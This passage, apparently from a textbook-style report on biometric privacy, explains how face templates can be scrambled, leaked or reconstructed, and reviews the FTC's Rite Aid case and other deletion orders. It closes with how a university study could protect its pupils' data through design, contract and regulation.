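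Scrambling protects a template as long as the key is secret, because the attacker's network would receive the numbers in the wrong places. If the key leaks along with the gallery, the thief can unscramble the templates and reconstruct the faces. Researchers are still working on transforms that remain hard to reverse. *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (2026), for example, looks for ways to strengthen one published method.

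Replacing a stolen key protects the system more than the people whose faces it stores. The team can scramble the gallery with a new key so that the old templates no longer match anything in it. But the thief still has those templates and can use them to search elsewhere, because the faces will change little over the next few years. Renewing templates also requires the original pictures or new ones. The smart card system, for example, makes users enrol again after a change of key.

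Systems can also leak information through their answers. If a program shows the similarity score, an attacker can submit a picture, alter it slightly, keep any change that raises the score and repeat until the system accepts the picture. The smart card reports only whether a face matched, which makes this attack much harder. *DiffMI* (2025) reports that many commercial services offer access to scores or even to templates. A classroom study can hide the scores from ordinary users, but whoever checks doubtful links will need to see them.

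This protection does not help if the team keeps the original video, because anyone with the video and an ordinary program can compute new templates in an afternoon without a key. The pictures in the video are also better than any reconstructed from a template. A team that has to keep the video could store one encrypted copy, give the key to the university's archive, and require the ethics committee's approval for each use. Deleting the templates would then still protect the pupils if a laptop is stolen, but not if the university later decides to search the video.

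### Are face signatures anonymous?

Companies that sell video analysis often call templates anonymous signatures. Milestone Systems writes that BriefCam "does not store biometric data in the traditional sense" and treats a face as an object, much like the make and model of a car. The company says that the signatures are used only to compare faces, that the customer keeps control of the data, and that the software does not connect to any outside database of identities.

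Limiting who can read the signatures is a real safeguard, since an outsider who can't reach the data can't misuse them. But it doesn't make the signatures anonymous, because that depends on what someone who can read them is able to learn. Milestone's own account shows that such a person can learn a lot, since the same kind of signature is used to find people on a watchlist and to measure how often a visitor returns. Milestone also says that customers who switch face recognition off can keep using the other functions "without processing biometric data", which implies that they process such data when it is on.

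*DiffMI* notes that templates carry enough information for a reconstruction attack to rebuild a recognisable face, although many systems treat them as anonymised and safe to store or share. Even without such an attack, one named photograph can identify the person behind a signature, as with Group 17.

A shop could come much closer to anonymity by scrambling all face templates with a random key and destroying both the key and the templates every night. It could still measure how long people stayed that day, but it couldn't tell whether they came back the next week, because the old templates would be gone and the new ones would use a different key. Companies that offer to count returning visitors can't work this way, so they should call their templates pseudonymous at most.

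### Rite Aid's watchlist

When a company stores faces without any of these protections, someone has to force it to delete them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has sometimes done this. It sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023 and settled the case at the same time. The court papers published with the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) include the agency's complaint.

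According to the complaint, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from about October 2012 to July 2020 without telling customers. The software compared everyone who came in with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people whom the company suspected of theft or other misconduct. Rite Aid told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Many of the pictures were blurred or badly lit, and the company generally kept them indefinitely.

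One bad picture could cause many false alarms. Staff at a Rite Aid store in the Bronx added a picture on 16 May 2020, and by July the system had raised more than 1,000 alerts for it, nearly 5% of all alerts in that period. Over 99% came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of these alerts, all of them bad matches. Another picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. The FTC says Rite Aid kept pictures active even after many false alerts. Removing each picture after its second false alert would have prevented most of them.

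For most entries on the watchlist, staff were supposed to approach the person and ask them to leave. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another store, they called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched with a picture that staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair". About 60% of the stores with the system were in areas where white people were not the largest group, while about 20% of all Rite Aid stores were in such areas.

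No court tested the FTC's allegations, because Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying them. The company disagreed with them and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. The alert counts are fairly strong evidence, since the FTC cites precise figures for particular pictures. The complaint is less informative about the overall error rate, because employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts.

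### The ban and the duty to delete

An order signed by a federal judge on 23 February 2024 bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores, pharmacies and online shops for five years. It also gives the company 45 days to delete all customer photos and videos connected with the system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them, including face templates. Rite Aid must confirm the deletion in a sworn statement by the same deadline.

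Rite Aid also has to identify the outside parties that received the material, tell them to delete it and forward their replies to the FTC. This duty does not cover government bodies, so the police can keep any pictures Rite Aid gave them.

If Rite Aid uses biometric surveillance after the ban, the order also requires it to check its gallery at least monthly and remove pictures linked to two or more wrong results. It would need a written deletion schedule, normally with a limit of five years, and would generally have to tell people when it added them to the gallery. A monthly check would probably have caught the Bronx picture within weeks.

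The FTC relies largely on Rite Aid's own reports to judge whether it has complied. Lying in a sworn statement is a crime, and the FTC can demand records and interview staff, but the order doesn't require anyone outside the company to check that the pictures were deleted. Independent assessors examine Rite Aid's general information security every two years, but that is different from searching old servers and backups for faces.

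Rite Aid closed before the ban ended. It filed for bankruptcy a second time in May 2025 and shut its last 89 stores that autumn, as Bacon (2025) reported in *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*. The order binds successors, so it would still apply to a buyer of the company. But a bankrupt company has fewer people who know where old copies are, and less money to look for them.

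### Other deletion cases

The FTC had already used this remedy against Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Sharpens Focus on Biometrics with Facial Recognition Settlement*, the 2021 settlement required the company to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, the templates of people who hadn't expressly consented, and any face recognition models built with users' pictures. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reports that the company, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already deleted all of this. The FTC promised to publish a report on its compliance. Paravision went on developing face recognition, and its algorithm is one of the two that scored the photographs of John Lennon in the first section.

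Companies can hold face photos for years before deleting them. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, in breach of its own privacy policy. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, in March 2026, without a fine. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April, although the agency had not accused the company of wrongdoing. Clarifai also told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had deleted the models trained on the photos. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but thought the FTC should have required it in the settlement, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026).

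By then Clarifai had held the photos for up to 12 years. Deleting a model prevents its future use but does not undo the effects of searches that customers have already run with it. The public also has only Clarifai's word that it found every copy.

### Design, contract and order

Suppose a software supplier helps the university team with its 36 pupils. The team could rely on the system's design, on a contract with the supplier, or on the hope that a regulator would step in if something went wrong.

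| | What it can guarantee | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nobody can steal a template that no longer exists | Someone keeps the video, changes the settings or copies the gallery early |
| Contract | The supplier owes the university a duty, and the university can sue | Nobody notices the breach, or a third party has the data |
| Regulator's order | A company must delete data and derived models, or face penalties | The regulator learns of the misuse late, or the company misses a copy |

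The team should rely first on good design, because it protects people without anyone having to detect misuse. But a software update could remove that protection. The French police received BriefCam's face search in an update, and a new version of the team's program might start saving unknown faces. The team should therefore keep the version it tested until the study ends.

A contract can cover risks that the software's design can't prevent, such as a technician copying files during a repair. The university could forbid the supplier to keep templates or train on them, require a report of any breach within 72 hours and reserve the right to inspect. The FTC's order sets the same limit for Rite Aid's suppliers. Access logs would help the university prove a breach, if the supplier's staff can't edit them. Contracts can also work against the people in the pictures. Rite Aid's first supplier disclaimed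 all responsibility for false identifications in its contract, and Rite Aid used the software anyway.

A regulator's order has the widest reach, because it can require models to be destroyed and bind people who never signed a contract with the victims. But Rite Aid had stopped using the system more than three years before the FTC sued, so the order could not help the girl whom staff had searched. Regulators may never hear of a small research project.

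Parents can't inspect the team's computers, so someone has to check for them. After the deletion date, a member of the ethics committee could ask the team to use the face filter to find one volunteer pupil in a recorded lesson. The search will be impossible if the team has deleted the gallery and the unmasked video. This test can't detect a copy on a computer that nobody mentioned, but it would catch the more common failure, where a team meant to delete the files but forgot.
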